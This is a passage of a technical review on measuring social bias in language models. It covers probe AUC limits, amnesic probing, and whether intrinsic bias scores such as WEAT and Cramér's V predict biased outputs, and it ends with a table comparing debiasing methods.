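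The area under the curve (AUC) measures the classifier's success. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the first group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

In their model, only a share α of the texts contains a group marker such as "woman" or "man". The vectors of the marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one per group. The centres are a distance s apart, measured in units of the spread within each cluster. The unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between the two, and their vectors contain no information about the group.

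The best possible AUC follows from drawing one text from each group and considering three cases:

- Both are marked, with probability α². The probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
- One is marked, with probability 2α(1 − α). The distance is now only half as large, so the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
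- Neither is marked, with probability (1 − α)². The ranking is a coin toss.

Adding these together gives

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If s is very large, both values of Φ are practically 1. With α = 0.3, the ceiling is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. So even if a model separates the groups perfectly whenever a marker appears, no probe can do better than 0.755 on these texts. A model with much weaker separation, s = 1, would have nearly the same ceiling, 0.76, if every text had a marker.

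The theory also gives the smallest share of marked texts that a test can detect. When the signal is weak, it is about

α* = 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where n is the number of test texts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84. With s = 1 and 300 texts, α* is about 0.29, so nearly a third of the texts would need a marker. A larger s helps only up to a point. With 300 texts, at least 5 to 6% must contain a marker for even a reasonable chance of detection, however far apart the clusters are. Below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

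The formula was tested for gender, race, religion and age on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT, and the chatbot model Qwen2.5-7B. When every sentence had a marker, AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and category. When 30% of sentences had one, AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the ceiling of 0.755, as expected from a probe trained on only 300 sentences. Across nine values of α, the typical prediction error was 0.015.

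The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Hai and Li built the dilution into the data by labeling the unmarked sentences at random. The measured separations, from 8 to 40, were also so large that s hardly affected the predictions. An AUC of 1.000 for "man" and "woman" only means that the vectors distinguish words with different meanings, as they should. This is not bias in Dusi's sense, because it involves no stereotyped property.

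Hai and Li checked for false alarms by running the whole procedure on random numbers that contained no signal. When they treated five repetitions on the same data as independent, they got false alarms 22 to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Dusi's 100 runs share nearly all their words, so treating them as independent could also produce too many false alarms.

The AUC formula doesn't apply to V, but a test of V can also be too weak to detect a real association. If the words are independent, the true V would have to be about 0.36 for a test with 60 jobs to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and about 0.18 for a test with 240 adjectives. DistilBERT's V of 0.18 for gender and profession is therefore not evidence that the association is absent.

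### A similar test on other models

One of Hai and Li's experiments closely resembles the categorical association test. They applied the gender probe, which was trained on sentences about men and women, to sentences that mention a job but no gender. Sixteen of the jobs had labels based on employment figures, with nine mostly done by men and seven mostly done by women. The probe's scores separated the two kinds of job with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. BERT's was 0.82 and Qwen's was the highest.

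This is useful support for Dusi's main result because it comes from different sentences and includes GPT-type models, for which Dusi's experiments with Pythia gave no clear result. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest, because they are calculated as if the 160 sentences were independent, when the sentences cover only 16 jobs. With nine jobs in one group and seven in the other, the AUC expected by chance has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a result would have to reach roughly 0.79 to be significant. The scores for BERT and Qwen are high enough, but the lowest score is not.

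Hai and Li also trained a probe directly on the job sentences and got an AUC of 1.000 in every model. They conclude that the vectors fully encode the stereotype. But each job appears in several sentence patterns, and their method of splitting the data keeps only identical combinations of job and pattern together. A job such as "nurse" could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and the probe could have memorised its label. A control task would test for this by assigning random labels to the 16 jobs and training a probe on them. If that probe did just as well, the perfect score would be very weak evidence that the vectors encode the stereotype.

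In another experiment, they tested the effect of a misleading feature by selecting training sentences so that gender tended to go with whether a sentence was about a job or a character trait. They then tested the probe on a balanced set. When this link was strongest, AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.62, presumably because the probe had partly learned to tell jobs from traits. The results for intermediate links were erratic, since each came from a single random selection. A similar drop is a risk when two word lists differ in more than one way.

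### From encoded to used

Even if the vectors do link nursing with women, the model may not use that link. The best reason to think it does is that training rewards good predictions. Information about which pronoun usually follows "nurse" helps a model fill the gap in "The nurse said that ___ was tired", so information that improves predictions is likely to be in the vectors because the model uses it to predict.

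Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this kind of reasoning by removing information from BERT's vectors and checking whether its predictions got worse. They started with a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech. If w is the direction that the classifier uses, scaled to length 1, then

new vector = h − (h · w) w

removes everything the vector h contains along that direction. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

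Removing any directions might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it was supposed to predict, which is why its accuracy before the removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
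| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

In the last two rows, a probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, yet removing this information slightly improved word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09, although six cases are too few to say much about the general relationship.

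"Not used" has a narrow meaning here. Removing information about phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words by about one point, slightly more than removing random information did. Elazar and colleagues also found that this information mattered more in the middle layers, so the model may have finished using it by the last one.

The large effects at the top of the table are less reliable. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions. When the researchers gave the correct grammatical relations back to the model and retrained its final part, accuracy recovered to only 74%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

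Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the tests in the first three rows. They lacked the data to repeat the tests of phrase boundaries. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, which would undermine the conclusion that the model uses those properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per category, calculated from the difference between that category's average vector and the average of the rest. For detailed parts of speech, this meant removing 45 directions instead of 765. Accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 94% after random removal. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 71%. So BERT appears to use parts of speech, but depends on them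 much less than the original 12% suggested.

None of these methods is guaranteed to remove only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues warn that a classifier may rely on features that only correlate with that property, in which case the procedure removes those features instead. A linear method also leaves behind anything encoded nonlinearly. In some cases, later layers recovered part of what the researchers had removed from earlier ones.

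A further difficulty for gender and jobs is that the categorical association test reads the job word's vector from the last layer. BERT uses that vector to predict the word at its own position. When BERT fills the gap in the sentence about the nurse, it uses the gap's last-layer vector, which it computed from the previous layer. Changing the last-layer vector for "nurse" would therefore not affect the choice between "he" and "she". The link could influence the pronoun only if it also existed in an earlier layer, which is likely, but Dusi's scores don't measure this. Last-layer vectors for job words do matter in some applications, such as a search engine that averages the vectors of all the words in a document.

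An amnesic version of the test would find the gender direction in an earlier layer, remove it from the vectors for job words, and check whether the preference for "she" after "nurse" weakens more than it does when a random direction is removed. Steering experiments address the same question by adding a direction to the model's vectors while it runs, instead of removing one.

### From association to wrong

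Dusi and colleagues treat any link between gender and profession as "a distortion in the representation and, thus, a bias", on the grounds that gender should not matter in decisions about jobs. The strongest case for this view is that the developers of a pre-trained model can't know whether it will be used to translate text or to rank job applicants, and an association between engineering and men has no legitimate use in ranking applicants. Even an accurate statistic about a group is a poor basis for judging one of its members, so the fact that most engineers are men should not count against a woman who applies for an engineering job.

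Dusi and colleagues also express the opposing view in the same paper, where they write that the models "have learned the real-world distribution of genders in jobs". If so, "distortion" seems the wrong word, because a distortion doesn't match what it represents. A model without any association would misrepresent a labour market in which most nurses are women. It might also do worse at legitimate tasks, such as working out who "she" refers to in a story about a nurse and a builder, though the story's own wording would usually be a better guide.

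One side compares the model with a world in which gender and profession are unrelated, and the other compares it with the world as it is. V suits only the first comparison. If a classifier assigned every job to the gender that holds most of the positions, and the word list were divided the same way, V would be 1, the score for the strongest possible bias, even though every placement would be factually correct. V would be 1 whether women held 55% or 95% of the positions in the female-leaning jobs, so it can't distinguish an accurate record from an exaggerated one. That would require a measure that compares the strength of each job's association with its actual percentage of women.

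The argument from accuracy is much weaker for associations between religion and character. Employment figures can confirm that most nurses are women, but no comparable statistic shows whether Muslims are "peevish". Such an association more likely reflects what people write about a group, including which events newspapers choose to report. Even if the news coverage is accurate, the association could be a very misleading guide to the group as a whole.

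Neither standard identifies a harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them on embeddings, and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. Thirty papers gave the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite hypothetical harms from later uses, such as unfair filtering of CVs, as their justification. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

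Their discussion of software that detects offensive language gives an example of such a statement. Some systems rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. This may cause websites to delete more of these tweets, lead their authors to write differently, and reinforce the belief that the dialect is bad English. Each of these harms affects identifiable people, and a researcher could look for each one separately.

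Blodgett and colleagues' position partly supports both sides of the dispute about accuracy. They regard stereotyping as harmful in itself, not only when it leads to someone losing a job, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. On this view, a system that keeps presenting nurses as women could do harm even if most nurses are women. But they also count it as a harm when language misrepresents how groups are distributed in the population. A model that erased real inequalities might be open to that criticism.

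A doctor may order a blood test before suspecting any particular illness, and the result is useful because earlier research has connected the test's values with illness. A developer could likewise want to know about an association before deciding what to build, but no such research supports the threshold of 0.2 for V.

Dusi and colleagues partly meet the demand. They name the groups and the prejudices they are looking for, such as a more negative view of Muslims than of Christians, but they don't say how a given association would affect anyone. For gender and profession, a fuller statement might be that women who apply for male-leaning jobs will rank lower than equally qualified men when an employer's search tool compares CVs using BERT's vectors. This statement names the harm and the people who would suffer it, and it could be false even if V is high.

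## Studies comparing internal scores with biased outputs

To find out whether internal scores predict biased outputs, researchers usually give each of several models an internal score and a task score, then calculate the correlation. Some instead compare groups or words within one model. For example, they might test whether a model that links Japanese names with Japan more strongly than French names with France also makes more mistakes about people with Japanese names. A developer choosing between BERT and RoBERTa needs the comparison across models, but after choosing, they need to know which groups the model is likely to treat badly, which only a comparison within the model can show.

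### Word vectors in two applications

Early work on debiasing word vectors assumed that a lower WEAT score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on two tasks in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. The first was coreference resolution, or working out whom a word like "he" refers to. The WinoBias benchmark pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with the same sentences using "she", and the bias score is the system's performance on the stereotypical versions minus its performance on the others. The second task was detecting hateful tweets in English and Spanish, where bias is the difference in performance between tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women.

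The researchers used word2vec and fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. Two sets of vectors would give only two points on a chart, so they created more sets by strengthening and weakening the stereotypes. They either removed selected sentences from the training text or moved the finished vectors for words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They then retrained the applications on each version.

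Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. found no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in applications that held across all 32 combinations of word lists, vectors, tasks and performance measures. Bias in coreference had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT scores for word2vec but none for fastText. The Spanish results showed no positive correlation overall. The team advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

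But the two sides often concerned different stereotypes. The English WEAT lists covered careers and family, maths and the arts, and science and the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the test data. For WinoBias, these were its own stereotypically male and female jobs, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". They calculated rank correlations across 45 versions of the vectors:

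| Internal score | Word lists | Gender bias in coreference | Gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Matched to the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Classifier score | Matched to the task | 0.56 to 0.67 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| WEAT | Original | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Classifier score | Original | −0.21 to 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.06 |

WEAT predicts bias in coreference well when it uses matched words, but not at all when it uses the original word lists. The earlier lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence against an internal score that targets the relevant bias.

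Katô and Miyao strengthened and weakened the stereotypes for a set of jobs and similar words, then used the same jobs in both measurements. These large, deliberate changes moved both scores, which suggests that the coreference system does use these associations. Ordinary models probably differ much less, so the correlation among them could be much lower than these high figures. Even when WEAT was zero, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.1 higher on the stereotypical sentences, a gap that a developer relying on WEAT alone would have missed.

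The results for hate speech may be weak because detecting it depends on much more than the embeddings of single words. For example, a tweet that contains a hateful word may be harmless. Coreference resolution is closer to what WEAT measures, since the system has to connect a pronoun with a job word.

The choice of performance measure can also hide bias. If the vectors link African-American English with hate, a detector will flag more tweets in that dialect, catching more of the hateful ones (higher recall) but also making more of its flags wrong (lower precision). The two changes partly cancel out in F1. Katô and Miyao therefore looked at precision and recall separately, and still found only small correlations for race, between −0.20 and 0.24 with WEAT.

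The classifier score in the table is the nearest relative of the categorical association test in these studies. It is a version of the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, which normally trains a classifier on positive and negative words and applies it to names of groups. Here the classifier learned to tell male pronouns from female ones and then scored the jobs:

score = (F − M) / (F + M)

F is the average probability of "female" that the classifier gives to stereotypically female jobs, and M is the average for stereotypically male jobs. With the counts from Dusi's BERT table in place of probabilities (16.6 and 7.1 of 30 jobs), the score would be 0.40, compared with a V of 0.32. Unlike V, the score is negative when an association goes against the stereotype. The score's correlation with bias in coreference was clearly lower than WEAT's, and Katô and Miyao consider it too weak to estimate one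 from the other. This may be partly because the classifier was trained on so few pronouns, whereas Dusi used about 100 gendered words.

### Nineteen language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used three internal scores: CEAT, which is based on word vectors from real sentences; Kurita's score, which is based on word probabilities; and StereoSet. To measure bias in outputs, they tested how often toxicity detectors built on each model wrongly flagged harmless text that mentions a group. They also had models continue sentences from Wikipedia and rated the continuations for toxicity and sentiment. For each model, they calculated the variance of a score across groups, such as religions, so a high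 number means that the score differs a lot between groups.

The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 of them were negative. Seven models were unsuitable for generating text, which left 12 for those comparisons. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 19 models about 0.46. Only two of the positive correlations were that high. The five correlations for StereoSet were also low, between −0.32 and 0.10.

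Matching the test words to the output measure also helped with CEAT, which normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic words instead, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity in outputs rose and the ninth stayed the same. The correlation for gender in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, while the other eight ended up between 0.04 and 0.56.

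Faulty test data also affected the results. Some of the Wikipedia openings about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content. After the researchers filtered these out, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment for religion changed from −0.42 to 0.11. The settings for generating text can affect results too. In a small test with five openings, the share of sentences rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6% when the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature (which controls how random its word choices are) from 0.5 to 1.

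Variance shares V's weakness of not showing the direction of a bias. If a model's vectors put Muslims near unpleasant words but its generated text is harsher about Christians, variance would be high for both the vectors and the text. The model would count towards a positive correlation even though the two biases have different targets.

### Fairness to users

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argued that researchers should not expect association bias to correlate with fairness. They consider a system fair if it works equally well for everyone who uses it, regardless of what it associates with words for their group.

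Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, who share a vocabulary of seven words. One word is positive, one is neutral and five are negative, including the names of the four groups. Each group uses only one of these names, which belongs to another group, and uses it only to express disapproval. People from the south, for instance, use "northern".

A classifier trained to recognise sentiment in this population's writing will associate all four names with negativity, which is a severe association bias, yet it judges everyone's writing correctly. If a developer debiases the word "northern" so that it no longer counts as negative, this does not help people from the north, who never use the word. It may harm people from the south, because the classifier no longer recognises one of their words for disapproval.

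The loss to the south isn't certain, because half of what each group writes is negative, and a classifier with no other clue could guess "negative" and still be right. But the point about the north holds. Debiasing the words for a group improves a system for that group's members only if they use those words more often or differently than other people do. Cabello and colleagues call this the In-Group Affinity Assumption.

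They looked for support for it in the social sciences and found many counterexamples. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. Children below college age tweet more about college than people of college age do. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. The main exceptions they found are reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use differently from everyone else.

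These examples show that the assumption often fails, but they come mostly from social media and politics. The assumption is much more likely to hold for CVs because applicants write about themselves, so a woman's CV is more likely to contain a woman's name or a women's sports team. The argument also leaves out people who are written about. The hypothetical search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's harms Mary whether or not it works well for women who use it.

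Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 models, including versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They measured gender bias with Kurita's score and two versions of WEAT. To measure fairness, they took sentences in which men and women had filled in a missing word, and compared how well each model's guesses matched each group's answers. One measure counts only the model's first guess, and the other gives partial credit when the person's answer is further down the model's list of guesses.

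They reported only whether each correlation was positive or negative, but the paper also gives the scores. The correlations below come from those scores, ignoring the direction of each bias:

| | Gap in first guesses | Gap with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Kurita's score | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| WEAT, word in a sentence | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| WEAT, word alone, first four layers | 0.19 | 0.61 |

Five of the six correlations are small, which fits the paper's conclusion that bias and fairness are uncorrelated. The sixth, 0.61, is above the 0.55 needed for significance with 13 models. With six correlations tested, it could easily be due to chance, but "uncorrelated" is too strong a conclusion from this table. The gaps between men and women were also small, at most 1.63 percentage points, so random error could account for much of the variation between models.

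### Names and nationalities in summaries

Comparisons within individual models give clearer evidence of a link. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied BART and PEGASUS, two pre-trained models that others had fine-tuned to summarise news. They collected Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities and swapped the names. In one biography, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still described him as an athlete from France and a French champion. BART's summary described him as born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

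As an internal measure, they gave the pre-trained models sentences such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___" and counted how often the most probable country was the one the name came from. These are the averages by region:

| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, nationality guessed from name | 14% | 55% | 71% | 35% |
| BART, summaries with the wrong nationality | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
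| PEGASUS, nationality guessed from name | 12% | 19% | 44% | 16% |
| PEGASUS, summaries with the wrong nationality | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

Across the 15 nationalities, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both models. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other news collections, it made fewer of these errors, but the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.94.

The internal score predicted which people a model would misdescribe, but was a poor guide to how often. PEGASUS recognised 44% of the Asian names, between BART's 35% for African names and 55% for European names. Yet PEGASUS gave people with Asian names the wrong nationality in under 5% of summaries, because it copies long stretches of the original text. The error rate also depended on the training method. Training only a small set of added parameters, instead of all of BART, cut the overall error rate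 from 12.9% to 6.7%.

Some correlation was almost inevitable, since a model is unlikely to describe Tsukahara as Japanese unless it has learned to associate the name with Japan. Some names are also more distinctive than others. Many American surnames are common in Britain too, which would make the nationality harder to guess and less likely to appear in a summary. Still, summarising a biography is a real task, unlike filling in a template. The errors also affect identifiable people, because the summaries describe French citizens with Asian names as foreigners.

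### The same sentences before and after prompting

Many people now adapt a model by giving it instructions, without further training. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) examines whether gender bias carries over when a model is adapted this way. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study that uses two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The two studies are not independent evidence because the same team conducted both.

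They blamed earlier disagreements partly on mismatched measures and used one measure for both sides. It comes from the 3,160 WinoBias sentences, which mention two jobs and a pronoun. For each job,

selection bias = how often the model picks the job when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

If a model chose "carpenter" in 80% of its sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the bias would be 50 points. To measure internal bias, the researchers let the model continue the text with its most probable words. To measure bias in its outputs, they asked it the same question as a multiple-choice prompt, with or without worked examples.

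Across 40 jobs, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every model. For question answering about other groups, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but it fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Scores from the categorical association test also varied most between models for religion and nationality.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether a pre-trained model's biases survive the training that turns it into a chatbot. The researchers compared versions of Mistral and Falcon from before and after training to follow instructions. Across jobs, the biases of the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, although the average bias fell from 41 to 34 points in Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon.

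The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is close to 1. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 points to 10 with a multiple-choice prompt. The same jobs leaned towards the same gender, but much less. Testing whether more biased models also give more biased answers requires comparing models, and four are too few. Their average biases before prompting and after prompting with examples correlate at 0.85, but with four models even 0.94 would not be statistically significant. One row of the results is also suspect, because the paper prints identical figures for Mistral and the smaller Llama model when prompted without examples.

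The larger problem is that the two sides use the same model, sentences, jobs and formula, and differ only in how the researchers ask the question. The result is good evidence that a prompt does not remove these preferences. (Some prompts can reverse them. Telling the smaller Llama model that people in stereotypically female jobs are men, and vice versa, changed the correlation to −0.62.) But the result doesn't show that a score taken from word vectors would predict these answers, or that either would predict how the model treats job applicants.

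### Normalised word probabilities

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, proposed a new internal score for models that generate text, the Relative Probability Association Metric. It uses prompts such as "These words are associated: man and ___" and looks at how likely the model is to continue with each word on a list. Then it divides each probability by the total for the list:

p(word) = P(word after the prompt) / sum of P over all the listed words

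Suppose that after "man" a model gave "math" a probability of 0.005, "algebra" 0.002, "poetry" 0.001 and "art" 0.002. The total is 0.010, so the normalised values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. They average 0.35 for the maths words and 0.15 for the arts words, a difference of 0.20 in favour of maths. If all four words were ten times less likely after another word, the normalised difference would still be 0.20, but the raw probabilities would make the association look ten times weaker.

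With GPT-2 and one of two prompt templates, normalising raised the score's correlation with people's ratings of how pleasant words are from 0.02 to 0.85. Hodel and colleagues had tuned the templates on GPT-2 with ratings of this kind, so the 0.85 is probably a little too high.

In one study, researchers asked the chatbot model Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from 1 to 5, and got usable answers for 398. The rank correlation between its ratings and the internal score was 0.73. People's ratings predicted the chatbot's answers better, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers also used the internal score to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and compared the results with the models' own classifications. The F1 score was 0.74 for the basic Mistral model and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews; guessing would score 0.5.

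The correlation of 0.73 is high for a comparison between an internal score and generated answers, but most of the words in this test don't describe social groups. Nearly everyone agrees that some words are pleasant and others unpleasant, and a model that has learned English will reflect this in both its probabilities and its ratings. But a chatbot's developers may have trained it not to express stereotypes, so it could link a religion with unpleasant words internally and still give that religion a neutral 3 out of 5. The test therefore doesn't show that the score predicts discrimination.

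When Hodel and colleagues applied their score to social groups, the results were in the expected direction in all ten standard WEAT tests for all three models, but they didn't compare these results with what the models write about the groups. That comparison would be hard because whether a model shows bias can depend on the prompt. In an example from their paper, Mistral-7B-Instruct shows no gender bias with one published prompt but shows it with another, and the base Mistral model shows the opposite pattern.

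### How a real link can go undetected

The correlations vary less chaotically when they are arranged by what each study compared:

| | Items compared | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Language models | 12 or 19 | −0.58 to 0.73 |
| Cabello and colleagues | Language models | 13 | −0.15 to 0.61 |
| Katô and Miyao, WEAT and coreference | Deliberately altered vectors, matched words | 45 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
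| Ladhak and colleagues | Nationalities within a model | 15 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, gender | Jobs within a model | 40 | At least 0.94 |
| Hodel and colleagues, word ratings | Words within a model | 398 | 0.73 |

Correlations across ordinary models are low and erratic, while the other correlations are high. Internal scores may really be poor at ranking models, but such a study could also miss a real link in at least four ways.

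Mismatched stereotypes are the best documented, since matching the words raised the correlations in both studies that tried it.

Random error is another. If both scores are noisy, the observed correlation will be smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

A score's reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. If the internal score and the output bias score each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between them would appear as 0.4. Low reliability is a realistic concern because SEAT scores from different template sentences often disagree, and changing the sampling temperature can triple the share of negative text.

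A study would also need about 47 models, more than twice Cao's 19, to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation were 0.4. Four of Cao's models were different sizes of GPT-2, and closely related models add less information than unrelated ones.

The fourth is a lack of variation. If all the models learned similar stereotypes from similar text, they would differ mainly in random error, and the correlation would be near zero even if the stereotypes caused every biased output. Katô and Miyao make a similar criticism of Cao's study, which included no debiased models. Deliberately altered vectors solve this problem but are less like the models people use.

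A low correlation can also mean that internal scores and biased outputs really are only weakly related. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and the fine-tuning data may contain their own biases. Steed, Panda and colleagues found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that biases in the fine-tuning data explained unequal treatment better than the pre-trained model's biases did. *Bias after Prompting* left the parameters unchanged, which may be one reason its correlations were high. Abramski and colleagues note that the earlier comparisons used only scores from a model's vectors or probabilities. Those comparisons did not test whether the word associations a chatbot gives when prompted would predict biased outputs better.

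### How a study can exaggerate a link

The main danger in these comparisons is measuring internal scores and biased outputs with nearly the same test. *Bias after Prompting* comes close to doing this, and *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows how much it can matter. An earlier study by Orgad and colleagues had found strong correlations between an internal gender score and several measures of biased output, all computed from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* repeated the comparison but measured the internal score on WinoBias instead. The squared correlation was 0.025, so the internal score accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in biased output.

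A study can miss a real link between internal scores and biased outputs if the word lists used for the scores have little to do with the task. It can also find a false one if both measurements share data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the stereotype the same in both measurements and change everything else. For gender and jobs, the internal score could come from template sentences about 60 occupations, and the output from a program that ranks CVs for the same 60.

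Repeated measurements can make a result look more certain than it is. *Bias after Prompting* ran each of its 40 jobs with five random seeds and treated the results as 200 data points. The internal score doesn't change between seeds, so the sample size is effectively 40. This hardly matters for a correlation of 0.94, but it could make a weak correlation statistically significant.

A third factor can affect both scores. If names from some countries are more distinctive, a model will guess those nationalities more easily and insert them into summaries more often. The internal score would still help predict the output, but changing the score might not change the output.

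### What this leaves open for Cramér's V

None of these studies used the categorical association test, so their correlations can't be assumed to hold for its score, V. The closest result is Katô and Miyao's correlation of 0.56 to 0.67 for a classifier trained on pronouns, but it comes from fixed word vectors with deliberately altered stereotypes. Dusi's thesis warns that biased vectors may lead to fair predictions and balanced vectors to unfair ones, and this warning therefore still applies.

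The published scores for BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are too few to establish whether internal scores predict biased outputs, because with four models only a correlation of about 0.95 or more would be significant. Comparing jobs within one model would be more practical. A researcher could take the classifier's raw score for each of the 60 WinoGender jobs, fine-tune the same model to rank CVs, and measure how much lower it ranks women than equally qualified men for each job. With 60 jobs, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35.

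## Experiments that change the model's internals and observe its outputs

An experiment can test whether an association inside a model causes biased outputs by changing the association, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the outputs again. A correlation between the two is not enough to show this. For example, a model might rank women lowest for the jobs it links most strongly with men, but the training text could have produced the link and the ranking separately.

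Suppose a program uses a model's vectors to rank CVs for engineering jobs, and puts women ten places below men with identical CVs. A researcher weakens the link between men and engineering in the vectors, and the difference falls to four places. If an equally large change in a random direction leaves the difference at ten, the link accounts for about six of the ten places.

Repairing bias inside the model is appealing in practice because a successful repair should carry over to many applications. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) points out that this works only if the part developers change influences the outputs. In its experiment with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, changing the bias in the input embeddings changed downstream bias.

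Real interventions are less precise than the CV example. A change meant for one association may also affect grammar or general knowledge, and the outputs may respond to that instead. Removing a direction tests whether the model relied on it, while adding one tests only whether the model responds to it, which doesn't show that the model was using it before. Removal can also miss a real influence, because a model may hold the same information in several places, as Gonen and Goldberg found with debiased word vectors.

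### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In early experiments, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced a pre-trained model's internal bias before fine-tuning it for two classification tasks, but this did little to reduce unequal treatment afterwards. Simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data didn't work either. Kaneko and colleagues found in *Debiasing Isn't Enough!* (2022) that models debiased by several methods relearned social biases during fine-tuning.

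These results are useful to developers because they show that such repairs don't last, but they are weaker evidence about whether the internal association causes biased outputs. Fine-tuning may have restored the association before anyone measured the outputs, in which case the experiment never tested a model without it. A researcher would have to measure the association again after fine-tuning to find out.

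Some debiasing methods also damage the model. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on StereoSet, including counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on text with the gendered words swapped. In their own version, a larger model rewrites the swapped sentences to give them more context. These are some of the results for BERT:

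| | Prefers the stereotype (ideal: 50%) | Prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 79.9% |
| Swapped words | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| Swapped words with added context | 57.8% | 78.7% |
| Repeated removal of gender directions | 49.2% | 50.3% |

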